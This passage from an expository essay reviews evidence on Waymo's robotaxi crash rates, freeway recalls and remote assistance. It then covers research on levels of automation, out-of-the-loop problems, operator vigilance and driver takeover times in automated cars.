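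Deaths are so far too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles. The researchers found none for Waymo over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Within these limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less than human drivers on the same city streets. This evidence doesn't extend to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data, or to supervised cars, where a human driver may have prevented a crash.

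### Freeways, roadworks and school buses

Neither the IIHS comparison nor Waymo's running totals cover freeways, where the company had the most trouble in 2026. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November, a few months after the cars had returned to freeways, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off again because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

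The cars had again entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States and filed a recall, and that it was still working on a remedy on 20 November. The company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

In one incident, a Waymo tried to get past a rolling road block, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being baffled the first time he encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

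Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing school buses with flashing red lights, and said that every affected vehicle had received new software by November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now examining whether that software worked, since most of the incidents it is reviewing happened afterwards, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

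People could not tell from a low crash rate on city streets how the cars would behave in a closed freeway lane, and the company's engineers may have misjudged a repair to their software. By the standard of the bridge, people still cannot predict well how driverless taxis will behave, although they have measured their performance well.

### The people behind the driverless car

The crash figures also reflect human help, because Waymo's cars can send requests to remote staff. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

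Waymo's remote assistance agents answer questions about confusing situations, and Waymo insists they don't drive. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes one exception, in which some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said they had never done this on the road outside training.

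The staffing makes this account plausible, because one person could not drive 43 cars remotely but could easily answer their requests for help. The fleet drove over four million miles a week. If it needed help as often as Waymo's cars in California did later in the year, at 4.9 stops per thousand miles, each agent would have handled fewer than two requests an hour.

Outsiders can do little to check how much depends on the helpers' answers. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies, calls the helpers' role "important and little-understood", and Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. The federal crash data put remote advice and remote driving in the same category. Waymo says that an independent audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's best practices. That may be true of steering and braking, but a service whose cars stop and ask for help thousands of times a week still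 needs people to keep it running.

Abbink and colleagues made their argument before any of these services opened to the public, and Waymo's record goes against part of it. A machine can now drive through complicated city streets without anyone supervising each movement, and crash less often than people do. Abbink and colleagues' remark about "always and everywhere" has held up better, as the freeway bans and the remote staff suggest.

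### How far the claim holds

Manual and fully automatic control are well understood only for some tasks. Manual control is well understood when a practised person tracks a target with a vehicle whose response engineers can write down. Automatic control is well understood when a machine has a known control law and its surroundings stay within stated limits, as with a lift or a conveyor. Neither a human driver in ordinary traffic nor a driverless taxi is understood this well. Researchers can give a crash rate for each, sometimes very precisely, but only after the miles have been driven and only for roads similar to those where the data were collected.

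In each of the successful cases, someone could describe the task completely enough to base calculations on the description. This is harder when a person and a machine share the work, because people adapt to whatever they control, which now includes a machine that is also a controller.

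## Degrees of automation and the search for a best middle level

When a machine does nearly all of a task, the person watching it tends to lose track of events and to respond badly when the machine fails. Researchers call this being out of the loop. Doing everything by hand avoids the problem but gives up the machine's speed and consistency. The obvious compromise is a middle level of automation, where the machine still does much of the work and the person does enough to keep up with events.

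Kaber and Endsley argued for this compromise in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). One of their examples is a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the pilots didn't notice the problem until the autopilot failed. The jet fell thousands of feet, and the pilots recovered it seconds before it would have hit the Pacific.

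Designers often automate whatever a computer can do and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching and approving. Kaber and Endsley think people are poorly suited to that work. They would rather divide each part of the task according to what the person and the computer can each do, including after a failure.

A good middle level has to keep most of the benefit while the automation works and cost much less than high automation when it fails. Whether such a level exists depends on the shape of two curves. Average performance at a given degree of automation is

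E(d) = (1 − p) · R(d) + p · F(d)

- d is the degree of automation.
- p is the share of occasions on which the automation fails.
- R is performance while the automation works.
- F is performance after it fails, scored so that a disaster counts heavily.

If R rises with d in a straight line and F falls in a straight line, E is also a straight line, and no middle level can be better than both ends. If F instead stayed level up to the middle and then dropped steeply, and failures were harmful enough, the middle would be best. Researchers therefore need to find out where the curves bend, as well as whether automation helps in normal running and hurts after a failure.

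### Thirty students and a screen of boxes

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They had more control over the decisions in some conditions than in others, and eventually the program failed. Those who had left more to the program had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide for themselves after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people receiving answers instead of working them out. After the failure, people did better at middle levels of automation than under full automation, but no better than under manual control. A middle level would therefore be worth having only if it helped enough while the system worked.

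Endsley and Kaber then ran a broader test with thirty university students. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre, each at its own speed. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the deadline. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The experimenters varied who formed the options, who chose among them and who carried out the choice, in ten combinations that Kaber and Endsley list as follows:

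| Level | Forms options | Chooses | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
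| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The only difference between levels 9 and 10 is that the person still monitors the screen at level 9. "Shared control" and "supervisory control" each refer to a single row of the table here, which is narrower than their usual meaning.

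Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation cut out three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

No level was best on every measure. The students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer only helped carry out their choices, and let the fewest boxes reach the deadline at levels 7 and 8. But after a failure they did worst at levels 3 and 8, which had each been among the best on one of these measures. At both levels the computer worked through a queue of boxes lined up in advance, and Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on future boxes and had stopped attending to the present ones. The trade-off between normal performance and performance after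 a failure therefore appeared even among the middle levels, which are meant to soften it, and it seems to have depended more on the queue than on the level.

Situation awareness differed between levels only on questions about what the situation meant. Odder still, the students answered those best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer chose the boxes or helped to choose them. Level 10 is full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having more time to look when they had less to do. That is plausible for a ten-minute trial with nothing else to attend to, but an operator with little happening on screen and a full day's work would probably turn to something else.

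Endsley and Kaber published the full account as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). It adds that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer formed the options together than when either did so alone, which does not fit the hypothesis well. Dividing functions between the person and the computer may therefore work better than having both perform the same function, although either arrangement counts as a middle level.

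Kaber and Endsley expected similar benefits in nuclear power plants, foundries and refineries, but the experiment gives little support for that. The students in it faced a failure every few minutes and knew how to do the whole job by hand, whereas a plant operator may wait years for a serious failure and then have to work out what has gone wrong.

The flight experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives clearer support for a middle level. Its partly automated system found and identified a target but left the pilot to decide whether to release a weapon. With this system, people responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than under manual control. The paper recommends on performance grounds, apart from any moral ones, that pilots keep the final decision. The result covers only one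 way of dividing one task, so it doesn't identify a level that would suit other tasks.

### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. They wanted to test whether more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

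They first ranked the automated systems within each experiment. A system had a higher degree of automation if it took over more of the same stage of the task, a later stage, or both. The four stages run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Manual control always had rank 0.

They then ranked the results. If people performed significantly better with one system than with another, the better system got a higher rank. If the difference was not significant, the two systems tied. The usual method would have been to average the sizes of the differences, but few of the original papers reported them in a usable form. The drawback of ranks is that a tiny but significant difference counts as much as an enormous one.

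For each experiment, they compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on every possible pair of systems. A pair agrees if the more automated system also ranks higher on the result, and disagrees if it ranks lower. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties, tau is (C − D) divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from +1, when the result always rises with automation, to −1, when it always falls.

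In an experiment comparing three systems, the most automated one might perform significantly better than the other two, which tie. The more automated system then performs better in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied. The version of tau that corrects for ties is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, a value that occurs several times in the published table. With only two systems, any significant difference gives a tau of exactly +1 or −1.

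Finally, Onnasch and her colleagues averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the expected direction:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with automation | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
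| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

People do the second task alongside the automated one, and doing it better suggests that they have attention to spare. The article's text gives the average for the second task as +0.03, but the eight individual values average +0.29, so 0.03 is almost certainly a misprint.

The evidence for a benefit in normal operation is convincing, but the evidence for the costs is less so. Only nine experiments measured what happened when people had to take the task back, and four of those showed no loss. All the tests were also one-tailed, looking for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, from 0.031 to about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and from 0.049 to about 0.10 for situation awareness, so neither result would meet the usual 5% threshold.

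The box experiment shows how much information the ranking can lose. The meta-analysis gives it a tau of +0.80 for workload, meaning that people found the work harder as automation rose. That is hard to reconcile with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which reports lower workload when the computer chose among the options. For return-to-manual performance, the tau of 0.025 indicates almost no overall trend, but the students did worst at levels 3 and 8, and a ranking from low to high averages out such dips.

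This limits what the meta-analysis can show about middle levels. It concludes that there is no clear optimum, because each increase in automation seems to add some risk, and it questions simple recipes such as "medium DOAs are best" (DOA is the degree of automation). That doubt is reasonable, but tau only measures whether a result steadily rises or falls as automation increases. If performance peaked at a middle level, tau could be close to zero, just as it would be if automation made no difference.

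### The boundary between advice and choice

Onnasch and her colleagues did find an apparent threshold. Six of the experiments compared a system that helped people understand a situation with one that also recommended or chose an action. In these six, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine takes over some of the choosing.

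There is good psychological reason to expect this, because people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. An operator who has been choosing the actions should therefore understand the situation better when the machine stops. For designers who worry about failures, the meta-analysis replaces the advice to aim for the middle with the more specific advice to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

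But the −0.90 is based on only two experiments; the table has no return-to-manual figure for the other four. The two values are −0.82 and −1, and both come from the same three researchers, Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch, two of whom also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The best-known estimate of where the danger begins therefore depends on one group's work and needs independent repetition, though this is no reason to distrust either experiment.

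The boundary might also matter less if people could see more of what the machine was doing. Slides on a NASA website argue that this transparency supports situation awareness and can reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. The meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays helped, but it included so few experiments that its authors were reluctant to conclude that such displays don't help.

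### Systems that nobody can rank

The ranking rules fail when one system automates an early stage heavily and another automates a late stage lightly. For example, a hospital might compare a program that makes diagnoses by itself with one that only suggests treatments. Ranking the two would require a common unit for both stages, and Onnasch and her colleagues say they have no confidence that one exists or could be built.

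They also say that none of their 18 experiments made this kind of comparison, but the box experiment seems to have done so. From level 6 to level 7 in its table, the computer does more to form the options, but the human does all of the choosing again. The same problem arises from level 3 to level 4, where the computer starts to help form the options but no longer carries out the choices alone. The table numbers these systems from 1 to 10, but the meta-analysis's own rules don't produce that order.

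Designers usually choose between packages that automate different parts of a job, such as better sensors or an automatic valve, rather than between an emergency alarm and a system that does everything. The ranking often can't put such packages in order.

### Students and licensed operators

The most persistent critics of the levels are Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who had worked with him on simulator studies of industrial control rooms. They reported in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, typically with a few hours' training on a laboratory task.

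The other four studies give the lumberjack effect little support. In a simulation of drone routing, military personnel performed worse in normal operation as the degree of automation rose. The degree of automation made no clear difference in a simulation of future military drones, or for air traffic controllers on any of six measures. Only the fourth study, with airline pilots in a full simulator, showed the expected improvement in normal operation. Jamieson and Skraaning remark that leaving out these realistic studies would presumably make the model look better.

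That is a fair criticism of how widely the meta-analysis applies, but four studies can't refute the effect either. The drone-routing study had only six participants, and the other drone study had three in each condition. Only the controllers' study measured how people coped after the automation broke down completely. The pilots' study supports the lumberjack effect more than its single figure alone would show, because the meta-analysis cites it elsewhere as a case where people did worse when the automation failed. The meta-analysis has no return-to-manual value for it, probably because the automation gave bad advice instead of breaking down completely.

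Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that levels of automation may be the wrong concept. They quote Jordan, who in 1963 blamed the lack of progress in dividing work between people and machines on "faulty concepts" rather than a shortage of facts. They also cite Price, who warned in 1985 that such methods needed huge amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. More than thirty years later, they think Price was right. They doubt that anyone can add up results from simple tasks to predict how a complex plant and its operators will behave.

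Their article replied to Kaber, who by then had doubts himself. By their account, he accepted that the experiments had given inconsistent results and that researchers should move from artificial tasks to realistic ones. But he defended levels of automation on the grounds that they are convenient and designers have nothing better. He wanted more finely graded models, and took SAE's adoption of a scale for driving automation as a sign that levels are useful.

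Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model which predicts poorly isn't useful, least of all for safety-critical equipment, and that a lack of alternatives is no reason to keep it. They are right that a tool can be popular without being accurate. Kaber's defence is stronger if the levels are only a vocabulary, because a designer can use them to describe who does what in a new system without believing that level 6 will produce fewer accidents than level 7.

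### A test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test of the lumberjack model in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the whole control room, using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, including manual. The model predicts that higher degrees of automation reduce workload and situation awareness and make failures harder to handle. Situation awareness instead rose at higher degrees, and the test found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

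Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack model, which concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. In the scenarios, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure system that was supposed to make the crew dependent kept working. A more capable aid that still works could easily help a crew with a stuck valve.

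This is their most damaging criticism. The result is still useful to a designer, because valves do stick while the computers work normally, and more automation apparently did no harm in that situation. But it can't show that the crews would have coped equally well if the procedure system had sent them to the wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured situation awareness. The questionnaire asked crews how important various plant readings were, not what the readings were at the time. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight.

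The remaining criticisms are that the experiment didn't measure routine performance and that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled failures. The small sample can't easily explain the rise in situation awareness, which was clear enough to detect with eight crews, so the dispute about that result is over the questionnaire.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and still warned designers that there was no good evidence for the model in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They called the shortage of real operators in their meta-analysis an "obvious drawback" and said it was an open question whether the effect applies to real workplaces.

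Researchers were still arguing about the same experiment in 2024. An experiment that could settle the argument would need many more crews, all of them licensed, and a procedure system that fails without warning after working well for a long time. Licensed crews are scarce, and each can be surprised only once or twice before it starts to expect a failure.

### Airlines and drillers try the levels

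Several airlines started with policies that explicitly defined levels of cockpit automation and ranked them in a simple hierarchy. After some experience of training and flying with these policies, they concluded that the hierarchy didn't exist. Jamieson and Skraaning quote this account from the 2013 report of a US aviation working group that studied how crews manage an aircraft's flight path.

Levels of automation can be hard to rank when parts of a task are automated separately. An airliner has an autopilot that steers, a flight director that shows the pilot how to steer, an autothrottle that sets the engine power, and a flight management computer that holds the route. Pilots can switch these on in different combinations. One pilot might steer by hand, following the flight director's cues, while the autothrottle sets the power. Another might let the autopilot steer and set the power by hand.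 Neither arrangement is clearly more automated than the other.

The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whichever combination suited the situation. They had a strong practical reason to want a simple scale, but they gave it up after trying it in daily operations. Their decision is not evidence that a middle level is unsafe, or that pilots should use more or less automation.

At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger said that a group working on automated drilling had spent five or six meetings on the levels. He asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was there, asked him to confirm this, the architect replied that the levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

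Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the same difficulty when they helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants. The designers needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that communicates for all of them. They also needed to know whether one crew member should handle that communication or whether the whole crew should hear it. Research on levels of automation did not usefully answer either question.

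## Supervising a machine and taking over from it

An operator who supervises an automated plant has to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to make people worse at both. Her argument, which she built mainly on process plants, runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
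2. People keep the tasks that nobody could think how to automate, and they also have to check the machine.
3. Nobody can watch attentively for long when very little happens.
4. People who stop controlling a process by hand gradually lose the skill and knowledge to do it.
5. The machine needs help when something has gone wrong, so the operator gets the hardest cases while out of practice and poorly informed.

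One consequence is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, found that 1,800 works had cited Bainbridge by late 2016, and he thought the problems remained unsolved. Some steps of Bainbridge's argument have much better evidence than others.

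### The work that is left over

Cars with supervised automation fit the first two steps quite well, since the driver must deal with anything unusual. But carmakers leave work to drivers for commercial as well as technical reasons. Several dropped eyes-off driving largely because too few customers would pay for it. Bainbridge did expect that some modes of operation would not be worth the cost of automating. She also expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component, which looks less likely now that people ride in driverless taxis.

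A company installs a computer because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

A driver supervising an automated car can see that it is heading for a barrier, but not whether it has detected the barrier. Waiting to find out leaves the driver less time to react, but a driver who brakes at every doubt gains little from the automation. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath that found a similar problem. A computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

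### Watching for something that rarely happens

In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double-length jumps. Bainbridge concluded from such research that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She warned that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

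Actively controlling a process seems to help people notice faults. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

Psychologists call the decline in attention over time a vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for it in people watching for hazards in a simulated automated car (*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, 2018). Their subtitle describes detection failures as "a matter of time". Drivers in a follow-up study detected at best close to 88% of the hazards, even in the first ten minutes, according to Rice Magazine. Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that drivers were not staying alert and that this got worse over time.

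Those results alone don't show that automation is to blame, because people also tire when they drive by hand. A later simulator experiment by the same researchers compared manual and automated driving over 40 minutes, with 26 participants, and found a more severe decline in automated driving. The experiment is included in a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

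Evidence from real roads is more mixed. For *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers a detection task in four partly automated cars. In such tasks, the driver responds as quickly as possible to a light, sound or vibration that comes every few seconds. Average reaction times were about the same as in manual driving, but they lengthened faster over time with the automation on. By contrast, a 2023 road study by McDonnell and colleagues found that reactions got quicker over time only when the automation was on.

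Wohleber and colleagues (2019) concluded that declining vigilance could also matter in surveillance missions where one operator supervises several drones. They found that people relied less on the automation for one task as time went on, so supervisors don't always rely on automation more as they tire.

It is unclear how closely watching Mackworth's dial resembles driving on a motorway. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving. They also found major differences between simulator and road experiments, and called real-world driving vigilance a promising area for future research. How much a driver has to watch also varies, from constantly moving vehicles on a busy road to miles of empty road where almost nothing may change.

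Attention probably declines during supervised driving, but the driving studies give no evidence of a sudden limit at half an hour. Bainbridge's claim that effective monitoring is "humanly impossible" is too strong for driving. The 88% figure raises a different concern, that drivers miss some hazards from the start.

### Skills that fade

An experienced process operator brings the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who lack practice can come to perform like inexperienced ones, because people lose the finer adjustments of gain and timing.

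Gain and timing also matter in McRuer's crossover model, where a person who reacts too strongly or too late makes the error grow. An operator who is out of practice may therefore make the process oscillate when taking over, and then can't easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the oscillation.

Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant and their sense of what it is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in a hurry cannot do this.

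All this is plausible, but the research she cites on process operators compares experienced people with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people as they stop practising. Strauch reports that a lack of manual practice played a role in a later aircraft accident, which is more direct evidence but only a single case.

The premise that manual skills fade without practice has had little testing in drivers. A typical takeover experiment lasts an hour or two, which is far too short for driving skills to fade. Most people with supervised automation also still drive by hand on ordinary roads. The premise may matter more for people who learn to drive in such cars and never get much practice without the automation.

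### Watching the road or waiting for a signal

Bainbridge concludes that the person gets the hardest cases when least prepared. How this happens differs between supervised driving (SAE Level 2) and conditional automation (Level 3). A Level 2 car may give no warning before it makes an error, so safety depends heavily on how well the driver watches. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away until the car signals them to take over, so safety depends on whether the car detects early enough that it is reaching its limits, and on how quickly the driver can respond.

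Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, point out that the official levels of automation describe what the driver should be doing. They propose classifying driving by what the person and the car are actually doing at a given moment. Under this scheme, the same car, running the same software and controlling both steering and speed, can be in three different states, depending on whether the driver watches constantly, some of the time, or not at all.

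This is more useful for studying accidents than the SAE level alone. A Level 2 driver absorbed in a phone is behaving like a Level 3 driver, but the car isn't guaranteed to alert them when they need to take over. Lu and colleagues also describe the argument that this middle region is an "uncanny valley", in which driving may be more hazardous than at higher levels of automation. In the works they cite, this argument is based on people's poor record as monitors. A comparison of crash rates would be better evidence.

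### From the signal to the steering wheel

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) while its driver reads. The lane ahead is blocked, and the car signals the driver to take over. The driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand what is wrong, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. At that speed, the car covers 90 metres in 3 seconds and 300 metres in 10 seconds.

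Researchers can time several points in a takeover, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road and when the hands reach the wheel. The hands may reach the wheel before the driver knows which way to turn it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly differed between scenarios, perhaps because getting ready is mostly a reflex. The paper therefore counts a takeover from the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

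*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, has the largest collection of takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that these averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Takeover time depends on how urgent the situation seems as well as on how fast a person can react, so the long times don't necessarily mean that those drivers were slow. In the experiment with the longest average, the car gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. At the other extreme, people who saw a conspicuous red stop sign braked after an average of 0.87 seconds.

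An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows how closely takeover time is linked to the time budget, the interval between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. It lists the average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The distances below assume a steady 30 metres per second.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Distance covered before takeover | Distance left |
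|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 34 m | 56 m |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 62 m | 58 m |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 81 m | 99 m |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 91 m | 119 m |

Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second every second. From 30 metres per second, the car needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. An average driver with a time budget of 3 or 4 seconds would hit a stationary obstacle unless they swerved, even though drivers with budgets this short reacted fastest.

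With a time budget of 7 seconds, the average driver can stop with 55 metres to spare, but a driver who takes longer than about 4.9 seconds to take over can't stop in time. The average is a poor guide because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. Conditions that slow the typical driver slow the slowest drivers even more, so designers would have to lengthen the time budget by more than the increase in the average.

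Across three methods of analysis, drivers reliably took longer to take over when the situation was less urgent, when they were using a handheld device, when they were doing a visual task, when they had not already taken over in the same experiment, or when they could only see the request instead of hearing or feeling it. Age had no consistent effect.

Dense traffic can delay a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. The drivers probably needed the extra time in dense traffic to locate the other cars. A handheld phone can add more delay than conversation alone, because the driver has to put it down.

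Earlier reviews suggested that less than 7 seconds was too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Liang and colleagues think no fixed figure will suit everyone. They propose that the car predict how long each driver needs in the current situation and add a margin. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes the car can predict how quickly a driver will take over before it issues the request.

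The research has other gaps that matter for safety. In lecture slides about the 129 studies, Martens and Zhang (2020), *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also warn that the studies measured how fast people took over, not how well. Almost all of the studies used simulators. For 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading at the wheel would take over.

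### What supervising drivers do with their attention

A takeover request helps only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. At Level 2 the driver often has to notice this without a request, so what drivers look at while the automation is driving matters more.

An influential early paper, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), averaged drivers' ratings of their workload over 32 studies. The ratings were 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7% when the car controlled both speed and steering. In 12 studies, drivers also did tasks on a display in the car. They completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more when the car controlled both speed and steering.

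The review's explanation was that people who steer have to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds or so. Automatic steering removes that need, but cruise control doesn't. The effect on situation awareness depended on what drivers did instead of steering. They could notice more than manual drivers if the experimenters asked them to look for objects around the car, but they noticed less if they took up other tasks.

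These results come from older research. The review's "highly automated" category included any system that controlled speed and steering together, so it combined what are now Levels 2 and 3. Vasta and Biondi instead compared manual driving with Level 2 alone, using 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen took place on real roads.

Each result is a standardised difference, which measures a change against the usual variation between results. About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the table, a positive figure means the measure was higher during partly automated driving than during manual driving.

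| Outcome | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and traffic | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Partial automation apparently doesn't make driving less demanding overall, but drivers look away from the road more. The finding about gaze is the most robust of the three, because it held for glances at the instruments and at other places off the road, and there was no sign of publication bias. The finding about side tasks is much weaker, because it depends on three simulator samples, and small studies with large effects seem to be over-represented in the literature.

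The lack of a significant effect on real roads is not very reassuring either. Researchers were often watching the drivers or had restricted their use of devices such as phones, and few people would text in front of an experimenter.

Vasta and Biondi offer several reasons why earlier studies of workload disagreed, including that researchers measured different things. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload under automation, while people rated their own workload as lower, though that difference was not significant. A slow reaction is also ambiguous, because the driver may be either overloaded or bored.

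Side tasks explain part of the disagreement over ratings. When drivers had another task to do in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly harder (a difference of 0.58). Without one, their ratings did not differ significantly. This makes sense if supervising takes about as much effort as steering but leaves more room for another task. It also explains part of the contrast with the 2014 review, whose workload averages used only self-reported ratings.

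In two studies, only people who had used such systems before did more side tasks with the automation on. Vasta and Biondi suggest that these drivers trusted the car too much or were relieving boredom. Both are plausible, but the studies didn't distinguish between them. The two explanations call for different remedies, since telling drivers about the system's limits might correct misplaced trust but wouldn't relieve boredom.

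### From glances to crashes

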